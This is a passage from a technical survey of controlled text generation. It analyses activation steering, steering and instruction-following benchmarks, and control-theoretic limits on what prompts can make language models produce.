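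Performance fell most clearly on arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning makes models less likely to work through a problem, which would explain why smaller models declined most. Nearly all the models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better, so the training did not simply flatten their probabilities everywhere.

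## Does adding a vector to a model's activations condition it?

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes between its input and output, usually by adding the same vector to them at every step. Training, by contrast, changes the model's parameters, and the decoders described earlier change its output probabilities. One vector, computed from a modest set of example texts, can make a model more cheerful or more likely to refuse a request, and the user can adjust the strength of the effect. In one special case, adding a vector exponentially tilts each next-token distribution. Even then, the finished texts do not generally follow the conditional distribution, and the derivation does not apply to steering as people usually practise it.

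### Making and adding the vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A list of several thousand numbers, called activations, represents the token, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the list after the last layer.

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs two sets of texts through the model, one with the desired property and one without it, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

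d = average activations with the property − average activations without it

During generation, the program replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αd, where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the property. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this vector, scaled to length 1, as the standard baseline.

Ideally, the two sets differ in only one respect. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a vector for lowercase writing by running the same 1,014 questions through the model with and without an added instruction to answer in lowercase. Subtracting the averages removes what the two sets share but keeps every average difference, including any the researcher did not intend.

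There are other ways to find a vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which the recorded activations vary most. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, and its weights can serve as the vector. Other methods train the vector directly. All of them assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.

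### The one case that is an exponential tilt

The last layer of a language model is linear and holds an output vector uᵥ for each token v in the vocabulary. The probability of v is proportional to exp(h · uᵥ), where h is now the list of activations entering this layer. Park, Nief and colleagues build their theory of steering on this formula in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026).

Adding αd to h just before this layer adds α d · uᵥ to the exponent, so the steered probability is

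q(v | s) = p(v | s) · exp(α d · uᵥ) / M(s)

where M(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is an exponential tilt of the next-token distribution. The score of a token is d · uᵥ, which measures how far its output vector points in the direction of d. The score does not depend on the text so far, so the vector favours the same tokens at every position.

By the theorem in the previous section, the tilted distribution is also the closest one to p(v | s), in KL divergence with the controlled distribution first, among all next-token distributions with the same average score. But this is a statement about one token at a time. Multiplying the steered probabilities over a whole text x gives

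q(x) = p(x) · exp(α · total score of x) / (M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₙ)

As with masking, the divisor differs from text to text, so this is not an exponential tilt of complete texts. Each step ignores what the base model is likely to write later.

The toy model from the first section shows the difference. Suppose longer answers are desirable, and the vector multiplies the odds of a comma by e ≈ 2.72 and has no effect on other tokens. The table compares the vector with a tilt that multiplies the weight of every complete answer containing a comma by e, and then with the limit of increasing strength.

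| Answer | Base model | Vector, comma × e | Tilt of complete texts × e | Vector, great strength | Conditional distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes." | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it is." | 0.300 | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.800 | 0.857 |
| "No." | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |
| "No, it is not." | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.200 | 0.143 |

Whatever the vector's strength, 80% of answers are still "Yes", because the program draws the first token before a comma becomes possible. Exact conditioning would raise the probability of "Yes" at the first step, since a comma follows "Yes" more often than it follows "No".

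A fixed vector also doesn't change with what the model has already written. If a text must contain a certain keyword, the exact rule favours the keyword until it appears, then uses the base model's probabilities unchanged, because future validity is 1 from that point on. The vector keeps favouring the keyword to the end of the text, even after the keyword has appeared.

Most models also normalise the activations before the final layer, dividing them by their overall size, |h|. With this step, steering gives

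q(v | s) ∝ p(v | s)ᶜ · exp(α d · uᵥ / |h + αd|), where c = |h| / |h + αd|

As α grows, the exponent c falls towards zero, which flattens the base model's contribution to the next-token distribution. In the limit, the distribution depends only on d and is the same at every position, regardless of the text. This is one reason strong steering damages fluency, even when the vector represents the concept perfectly.

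### Why the derivation fails at earlier layers

People rarely steer at the final layer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies most of its vectors at layer 20 of models with 26 and 42 layers. Every later layer then transforms the added vector. For a small α, the change in the final activations is roughly α J(s) d, where the matrix J(s) describes how those activations respond to small changes at the steered layer. The score of a token therefore depends on the prefix s. For a larger α, this approximation is no longer accurate, and the score also depends on α. Later tokens also draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a change at one position affects everything the model writes afterwards.

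Any distribution q can be written as a tilt of any distribution p that allows the same tokens, by defining the score of each token v as log [q(v | s) / p(v | s)]. Calling the result of adding a vector a tilt in this sense therefore explains nothing.

A score that depends on the prefix could be an advantage, because the exact next-token rule also needs a correction that depends on the prefix. If a middle layer represents how the text is likely to continue, adding a vector there might approximate future validity. But the vector is calculated as an average difference, which isn't designed to do this. Conditional pretraining, described two sections ago, avoids the problem by training the model with the condition from the start.

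### Side effects within a single step

Even at the final layer, a vector can shift probability to unrelated tokens. Suppose a model gives "father" probability 0.45, "mother" 0.05 and "friend" 0.5 after "He is my". A user wants "mother" to take the place of "father". A vector that adds 2.2 to the exponent of "mother" and subtracts 2.2 from that of "father" swaps their probabilities and leaves "friend" at 0.5. If the vector also adds 1 to the exponent of "friend", its probability rises to 0.73.

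Park, Nief and colleagues observed such leaks in Gemma-3-4B when they used a linear probe to push verbs towards the third person. In a context where the next word could be "maintain" or "operate", intermediate strengths moved a good deal of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", rather than directly to "maintains" and "operates".

Their alternative, dual steering, moves the average output vector of the next token along the probe's direction, instead of moving the activations. They prove that, among all activations with the required probe value, this minimises KL(original ‖ steered). A tilt minimises KL(steered ‖ original). Changing the concept adds less to this second divergence when the tokens that carry the concept are rare, so the optimum can shift probability away from both "father" and "mother".

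They also prove that dual steering disturbs the other concepts as little as possible, under two assumptions. The probe must give the exact probability of the concept for any activations, and the concept must split every pair of tokens, such as "father" and "mother", in the same proportion. They acknowledge that real probes and models may violate both. In their tests on grammatical forms, switching from English to French, and image retrieval, dual steering still preserved the other probabilities better than adding the probe vector did. The proof and the tests concern one output distribution at a time, and the researchers leave intermediate layers to future work.

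### A guarantee about activations

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, apply control theory to steering. They train a linear probe at each layer to predict a property of the text, such as toxicity, and the user sets a permitted range for the prediction. If the prediction is within the range, the program does nothing. Otherwise it adds the shortest vector that brings the prediction back to the nearest limit. For a probe with weights w and an upper limit P on the predicted probability, that vector is

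[log(P / (1 − P)) − w · h] · w / ‖w‖²

For example, if w · h = 2, the probe predicts toxicity with probability 0.88. A limit of 0.01 corresponds to w · h = −4.6, so the program moves the activations along w until w · h has fallen by 6.6.

The proof is exact, but it guarantees only the probe's prediction. Cheng and Amo Alonso note that a guarantee about the text would require the probe to be right for every activation the model can reach, which it rarely is. In one experiment, they steered three models from English to Spanish and had a separate classifier estimate the probability that each output was Spanish. Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.913 on text similar to the probe's training data but 0.287 on prompts containing code, although the method applied the same limit to the probe's prediction in both cases. Gemma often wrote in another Romance language instead. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did much better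 on code, averaging 0.889 and 0.931.

Stricter limits steadily lowered the share of unwanted outputs for toxicity and sentiment, but never to zero. The controllable set, which is the range of results a method can reach, was wider for sentiment than for toxicity.

The correction differs from conditioning even within the space of activations. It moves every set of activations that exceeds the limit to a point exactly on the limit, so probability accumulates there. Conditioning would discard those cases and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The smallest change in activations also does not give the smallest KL divergence between output distributions.

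### Steering as a change of belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give a Bayesian account. They treat a model as holding beliefs about hidden concepts that explain the text, such as what sort of character is speaking. Examples in the prompt add evidence for a concept, while steering changes its prior probability. The two effects add up in the log-odds:

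steered log-odds of the concept = log-odds given the text + a

where a depends on the steering strength.

If this were exactly true at every step, steering would sample complete texts from a well-defined distribution. Suppose a model's stories are 10% happy and 90% sad, and the model uses Bayes' theorem to infer which kind it is writing. Adding a = log 9 at every step then makes exactly half the stories happy and half sad, without changing the proportions within each kind. As a grows, the result approaches the distribution conditioned on the hidden concept "happy". Unlike the tilt at the final layer, this change would account for the rest of the story, because the probability the model assigns to "happy" applies to the whole text.

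But the account is a model fitted to observed behaviour. A good fit shows that the log-odds of a behaviour respond regularly to examples and steering strength, but the vector may still change more than one belief, and the steered texts may differ from the mixture in other ways. Conditioning on a hidden concept can also differ from conditioning on a checkable property, since a text written in a happy spirit may still fail a test for happy endings.

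### Directions that curve

Raval and colleagues question whether steering should move activations in a straight line. If activations lie on a curved surface, adding a vector moves them off it, to values that the model's later layers have rarely received. Their method uses polynomial kernel PCA to map the activations to new coordinates in which some curved patterns become straight. It adds the steering vector there, maps the result back, and restores the part of the original activations that the new coordinates could not represent. The steered activations follow a curve in the original space.

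To test for curvature, they trained neural networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They then compared the length of the shortest path along the reconstructed surface with the straight-line distance between the coordinates. The ratio was often far from 1, which they take as evidence against a flat space. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by their definition, a flat surface would also give a ratio of 5 if the network stretched its coordinates fivefold. Their calculation also deliberately lengthens paths through regions where the networks disagree.

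Tests on artificial data gave clearer results. They used two classes of points on a sphere in a 512-dimensional space and varied the sphere's curvature. At high curvature, points steered by the curved method strayed only about a third as far from the surface as linearly steered points did. The curved method also reportedly outperformed linear steering consistently on behavioural traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. These results support using curved paths but don't connect them to any target distribution. Staying on the surface only makes the activations resemble ones that the model produces naturally, whereas conditioning would also require them to occur in the right proportions.

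### Broad concepts and exact strings

Steering benchmarks measure whether the desired behaviour appears and what else changes. None of the five below compares steered texts with the conditional distribution.

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes its 500 concepts from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in Google's Gemma 2 models. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. When five people rated sample answers, their ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.58 and with one another's at 0.57.

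Prompting often beat activation steering on AxBench, and even simple baselines beat vectors taken from sparse autoencoders. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the result depends on how specific the request is. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels. Level 1 requests specify what to express, such as enthusiasm; level 2 requests specify how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis; and level 3 requests require an exact string, such as the word "hooray". GPT-4.1-mini rates each output from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

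RePS trains the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At level 1, the difference of means and RePS slightly outperformed the prompt. Level 3 contains the hard constraints, which a program can check by searching for a string. At that level, the difference of means had almost no effect, while the prompt worked as well as before. This failure fits the analysis above, because writing an exact string requires a different push at each token, and none once the string is complete.

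Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with five formatting rules. A program checked whether each answer followed the rule, and a language model checked whether it still made sense. The steered models did best at writing in lowercase, which requires the same preference at every token. When the answer had to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every steering method scored 0% on all three models tested. Averaged over the five rules, the best steering method for each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for a prompt.

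### How strength trades the concept against everything else

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of two methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. As they raised the strength, the model tended to express the concept more clearly at first, but beyond a certain point it followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. The harmonic mean of these three scores therefore peaked at a moderate strength. The pattern was clearest at level 1.

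Yang and colleagues measure these side effects more broadly. Their benchmark, SteerScope, tests 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using AxBench's concepts and judge. It checks for declines on 11 measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They divide each decline by the width of the measure's scale, then average the results.

A-PSR, the steering method with the highest overall score on AxBench, learns a direction at every layer and adjusts the strength from token to token. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, more than prompting did, and lowered the other measures by an average of 12% of their scales. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger average side effect. This result barely depended on how the measures were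 weighted. Yang and colleagues drew the weights uniformly at random a million times, and in more than 99.8% of the draws for each model, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and average side effect.

The next table shows part of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The first three numerical columns show changes on the 0-to-2 scales for English instructions. The last column shows the share of the gain in the overall score that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters.

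| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The difference of means, the simplest method and the easiest to analyse, reduced relevance and fluency nearly as much as it increased concept expression. In other languages, its concept gain stayed at 0.31, but the losses more than doubled.

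Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this kind of test, because the concept the answer must discuss often has nothing to do with the question. The best possible balance between the two ratings is unknown, so prompting is a more useful comparison than a perfect score.

### Choosing the strength on the test

Trying many vector strengths and reporting the best test score overstates how well the method works. If 14 strengths are equally good and the random errors in their measured scores are independent, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.7 standard errors on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each strength gets ten ratings, that is 0.43 points, which is large on a scale from 0 to 2. With 5,000 ratings per strength, it is 0.02 points.

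Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method, from up to 14 candidates, using the same 5,000 answers on which they measured its overall score. They acknowledge that this may make the score optimistic. The random error should be small with so many answers. But the chosen strength may suit those concepts and instructions better than new ones, and more ratings of the same material cannot correct for that. The prompt had only one setting, so the procedure favoured steering, which makes the advantage of prompting more convincing.

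Xu and colleagues instead chose the strength using separate validation questions, which avoids the problem. But each concept had only five of these questions, so random error could easily have led them to choose a poor strength, which would make steering look less effective than it could be.

### When the wording of the input changes

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fix the steering strength on held-out data and then change the input. They test eight behaviours, including power-seeking, sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. All questions are multiple-choice, so they can measure the probability of the target answer without a judge. They compare four steering methods with the unsteered model, but not with a prompt.

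A method must pass three tests, which they call gates:

- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the results must not vary too much between questions.
- **Capability:** accuracy on general benchmarks must not fall by more than two percentage points.
- **Robustness:** the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its original value under the worst change to the input.

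The main comparison, on refusal, applied two methods, the difference of means and a probe-based method, to four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the difference of means raised the probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77, less than the required increase. The difference of means passed the capability gate on all four models, while the probe-based method passed it on none. Only the difference of means on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

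Encoding the question in Base64, a scheme that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits, was usually the worst change. On the hallucination questions, it lowered the probability of the target answer from 0.78 to 0.49 for Llama-2-7B-Chat steered with the difference of means. Nearly every combination of model and method ended up between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give, so these older, small models may have been unable to read the question. The test compares the steered model with itself on normal text, so it cannot distinguish a failure of steering from a failure to decode.

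A milder change, giving the model a role, lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.67 in the same case, but on the refusal questions it raised the probability for Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86. A vector's effect therefore depends on the surrounding text, as expected, since later layers transform the vector.

### Tasks with several steps

RealControlBench tests whether steering helps models complete longer tasks. Cai and colleagues compared up to six steering methods with a prompt on three models. For tool use, the model had to decide whether to call a software function, ask the user for missing information, or decline because no suitable function was available. To earn the follow-up score in the single-turn test, the model had to make the right decision and then a correct call once it received the missing information or function. The multi-turn test used 600 longer conversations in which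 functions actually ran. A program checked the results, and a language model judged requests for information and refusals.

Each cell below gives the success rate without control, with a prompt, and with the best steering method for that model.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up after one decision | 13.0% / 24.5% / 18.3% | 2.0% / 20.8% / 4.0% | 20.5% / 45.3% / 26.5% |
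| Multi-turn conversations | 8.3% / 9.5% / 10.5% | 3.0% / 4.7% / 7.0% | 0.5% / 1.0% / 1.2% |

Steering did better than prompting in the multi-turn test, but by only 6, 14 and 1 of the 600 conversations. The best steering method also differed between models, so the table compares one prompt with the best of five or six steering methods, chosen after seeing the results. This exaggerates the benefit of steering, as does choosing the steering strength that scores best on the test.

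Steering also shortened reasoning on mathematics problems, but mainly on one model and with a large loss of accuracy. The goal was to use fewer words without losing accuracy. On Llama, the strongest vector cut the length by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%. On Qwen, a prompt cut the length by 42% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while no vector cut the length by more than about 3%.

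## Which requested values can prompting reach?

Prompting beat activation steering in most of the tests above, but a user may still ask for a sentence with an average word length of nine letters and never get one. Engineers study such limits with control theory, which is used to design autopilots. They work out which outputs some permitted input can produce from a given starting point, and whether those outputs are the same from every starting point. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) applies the theory to generative models at several levels, from the layers that process each token, where activation steering is an input, to the exchanges with a user, where a prompt is an input.

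### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines reachable and controllable sets for a conversation with a model. The conversation begins with some opening text. The user then sends inputs from a permitted set, the model replies, and a fixed measure assigns each reply a value, such as its length. The reachable set from a given opening contains every value that some permitted input can produce. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening.

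Their toy example has four openings: an empty conversation, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The permitted inputs are requests for a sentence of length 1 to 10. Suppose lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, and the other lengths from fewer. No length is reachable from all four, so the controllable set is empty. A looser definition allows a length to be unreachable from up to a share α of the openings. With α = 0.25, the controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}.

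Calibration, unlike reachability, concerns whether the value produced is the one requested. If a request for length 5 always gave 8 and a request for 8 always gave 5, both lengths would be reachable, but the user would always get the wrong one. Two image generators that Cheng and colleagues tested could produce the whole range of colour saturation, yet the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

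A model that samples its tokens can eventually produce almost any text, so nearly every value would count as reachable. To avoid this, the method ignores values that occur with probability below a chosen threshold p. The main experiments use greedy decoding, which gives each input a single output and suits tasks with a definite goal.

### Ten-token prompts

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied the reachable set of a prompt in *What's the Magic Word?* They took 5,000 excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For each excerpt, they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before it, would make a chosen token the most likely next token.

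The search for a prompt that made a chosen token the most likely next token succeeded more than 97% of the time when that token was the one that actually came next in Wikipedia. This held for all three models, which had 7 to 40 billion parameters. The search succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were most likely before the prompt was added, and 46% of the time on Falcon-7b for tokens picked evenly from the whole ranking. Even some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

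These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Proving that is hard in general. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a prompt of limited length produces a given output under greedy decoding is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

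Bhargava and colleagues prove that some outputs are unreachable for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text alone pushes the layer's output too far from the desired direction, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The distance a prompt can correct is at most proportional to k. The proof does not extend to a whole model.

### Estimating the set by sampling

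Optimised prompts are often strings that no user would write. Cheng and colleagues instead sample ordinary requests and record what comes back:

1. Divide the possible values into N bins. For a formality score from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, N is 10.
2. From one opening, run m dialogues with randomly drawn requests, and record which bins the replies reach.
3. Repeat this for k randomly drawn openings, and keep only the values reached from all of them.

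The number of dialogues follows from a short argument. If a random dialogue lands in some bin with probability at least p, then m dialogues all miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N. For ten bins, with p and δ both 0.05, the answer is 104 dialogues. The argument assumes nothing about how the model works. In a check with Gemma3-4B, 104 dialogues were enough to meet the guarantee, and about 40 would have been.

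A similar formula gives the number of openings:

k ≥ log(ε δ′) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits the error from values that wrongly stay in the estimate, and δ′ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%, the two formulas give about 62 openings and 200 dialogues from each, or about 12,400 dialogues in total. Each opening needs more than 104 dialogues because the permitted chance of error must now cover all the openings together.

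The estimate can omit values that belong in the controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never does. In their toy example, each of the four lengths fails from one of the four openings. All four lengths qualify at α = 0.25, but a program that tried every opening would keep none of the lengths. A value missing from the estimate may therefore still be reachable from most openings.

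The guarantee holds only for the chosen measure and the chosen distributions of requests and openings, so rewording the request template requires a new experiment. "Unreachable" here means that requests of the tested kind rarely or never produced the value. An optimised prompt might still produce it.

### Asking for a given formality

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for a story with a given formality, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. A neural classifier scored each reply. If the score didn't match the request, the model received an automatic message with the requested score, the actual score, the direction of the error and a request to try again. Each dialogue had up to five turns.

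Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The researchers had checked by hand that suitable texts exist even at the extremes, so the missing values were possible to produce.

The examples had formalities of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and in the published dialogues Qwen3-4B mostly imitated the one closest to the request, changing a few words. For a request of 25.65%, it turned "Wow I'm so tired" into a complaint about being tired of the weather. If the examples scored exactly as labelled, copying the closest one every time would miss the request by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with Qwen3-4B's typical error of 0.09. Full coverage in this test therefore doesn't require much ability to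 judge formality.

Feedback did not reliably bring the replies closer to the target. They often overshot it, especially when the prompt contained examples, and in other cases the feedback had almost no effect. For example, when asked for a formality of 96.31%, Qwen3-4B first scored 99.72%. After repeated feedback that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location" with three different endings, all scoring above 99.6%, then repeated the first. The test counts this as a success because the final score is within the tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points).

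In a separate test without examples, larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, but their accuracy improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. That is better than the average error of 0.33 from choosing formality at random, but no better than the 0.25 from always writing text of formality 0.5.

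Results on one task did not predict results on another. The next table shows how much of the requested range was in the estimated controllable set after five turns, with five examples in the prompt.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality from 0 to 1 | not all | all | all |
| An even or an odd number | not all | all | not all |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | not all | not all | 80% |
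| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but not from enough openings to count as controllable. The figures for word length are hard to compare with the rest because a tolerance of 0.1 letters divides the range of lengths into 80 bins. Even a model that always produced the requested length would land in each bin only 1.25% of the time, and the guarantee covers only bins with a probability of at least 5%.

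All of these are small models, and the experiments don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

### Commercial models and reading levels

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper, faster versions of their makers' models, by requesting reading passages at five levels of difficulty. Each level is a band of US school grades, and a program calculates a passage's grade by averaging four readability formulas. Across the three models, each tested on 38 passages, a single prompt produced a passage in the requested band between 21% and 32% of the time.

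At the two easiest levels, the text was too easy by about 2 to 3 grades. At level 3 it was too hard by about 6 grades, and at levels 4 and 5 by about 9 to 12. A request for level 3, centred on grade 11, therefore produced text at around grade 17, the centre of level 5. Someone who wanted level 5 could have asked for level 3. But average difficulty jumped from about grade 6 or 7 at level 2 to grade 17 at level 3, so changing the requested level would not reliably produce text between those grades.

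An editing loop did reach those values. A program measured an existing passage and prompted the model to replace words or restructure sentences. It kept an edit only if the result was closer to the target and retained enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. With at most five rounds of editing, and fewer than two on average, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages ended up in the band. This test used DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of Gemini. The reachable values thus depend heavily on which inputs are permitted. Feedback may have done less in the formality experiment because each new reply replaced the last one even if it was worse.

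The comparison is inexact because the single prompts started from a topic and the loop from a finished passage. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the loop optimises the same score that defines success. The formulas count surface features such as sentence length, so moving a passage into the right band may not make it easier or harder for a person to read.

### Changes that nobody requested

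A prompt can change a text by the wrong amount, and it can change properties that the user wanted left alone. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure these two errors separately. They score texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text is a point in a four-dimensional space and each request is a move from one point to another. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. The side effect is the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

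Suppose a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.3, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with nothing else changed. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.5. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36 in total, so the side effect is 0.2/0.36 ≈ 0.55.

Chang and colleagues made 2,048 requests to rewrite a text, each involving changes on three of the scales. The prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers, so some miscalibration was unavoidable. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects barely improved with size, and the best median side-effect score in the Llama family was 0.72. More detailed prompts reduced the smaller model's miscalibration, but its side effects remained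 severe.

When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal as well. It was less accurate when a request went against this tendency, for example by asking for harder but less formal text. The median distance from the requested point was 0.54 for such requests, compared with 0.40 for requests to change difficulty and formality in the same direction.

Exact conditioning also shifts anything correlated with the constraint, so a change in formality does not prove that a sampler is wrong. But a preliminary analysis by Chang and colleagues suggests that much of the link between difficulty and formality here comes from the models themselves.

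Better rewrites were possible but rare. The best of four attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model had a median distance of 0.40 from the requested point, slightly better than the 0.43 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, reduced the distance by at most 0.03.

Reinforcement learning made good rewrites more common. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, it reduced the mean distance from 0.30 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the best of 128 attempts without training. The mean side effect rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but this comparison favors the untrained model, which returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases and so caused no side effects in them.

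### Possible texts that no short prompt produces

A language model gives every text a positive probability unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. The base model can therefore be conditioned on any property that at least one text has, even the property of being one particular text. There are too few short prompts to reach every such property.

Yu and colleagues prove by counting that, for any transformer, prompts of limited length cannot make every text likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens. Each prompt can give a probability of at least 1/2 to at most two texts, so all the prompts together can do this for at most 2 × 10⁵⁰ of the 10⁵⁵ texts of eleven tokens. At least 49,999 in 50,000 of those texts are therefore out of reach at that probability, whatever the model. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so the theorem does not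 rule out any particular sentence that a user might want. A longer prompt could also quote the text and ask the model to repeat it.

Rejection sampling from the prompted model may still produce outputs with a property that prompts alone cannot reliably produce. Importance weights then correct for how the prompt changes the base model's proportions.

Conversely, knowing that a value is reachable tells us little about the conditional distribution. Qwen3-4B can reach a formality of 25% by writing a single complaint about the weather, whereas the conditional distribution includes every text of that formality, with the same relative probabilities as under the base model. Bhargava and colleagues listed as an open problem how closely a prompt can bring a model's whole output distribution to a chosen target.

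## How do benchmarks test whether an output meets its constraint?

Most tests of controlled generation, including CommonGen and the steering benchmarks described earlier, score one output at a time. If a program can check the constraint, the usual score is the pass rate, the share of outputs that satisfy it. The pass rate takes little computation and is easy to reproduce, but it depends heavily on which constraints the benchmark includes and how the benchmark treats cases that a system does not attempt.

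### What counts as a pass

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. This widely used benchmark has 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, avoiding commas, or ending with an exact phrase. To make the 541 prompts, the researchers attached up to three instructions to an ordinary request, removed contradictory combinations, varied the wording, and then edited each prompt by hand.

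Even a simple check can wrongly reject an answer. If an answer must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting symbols make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore reports two scores. For the strict score, it checks the answer as written. For the loose score, it also checks versions with the formatting symbols, the first line or the last line removed, and counts a pass if any version passes. This allows a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that meets the word limit only with a line removed.

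When a prompt contains several instructions, a benchmark can score each one separately or require the answer to follow all of them. If a model follows each of three instructions 90% of the time, independently, it follows all three 73% of the time. GPT-4's strict score in 2023 was 83.6% per instruction and 76.9% per prompt. The score per prompt is closer to the definition of a constraint used so far, because all the instructions together determine which texts are permitted.

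No program can decide whether an answer has "a funny tone", so some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. According to *LIFT* (2026), InFoBench splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, and ComplexBench combines fixed rules with GPT-4's judgments. Model judges can check many more kinds of request than programs can, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the results depend on the judge's quality.

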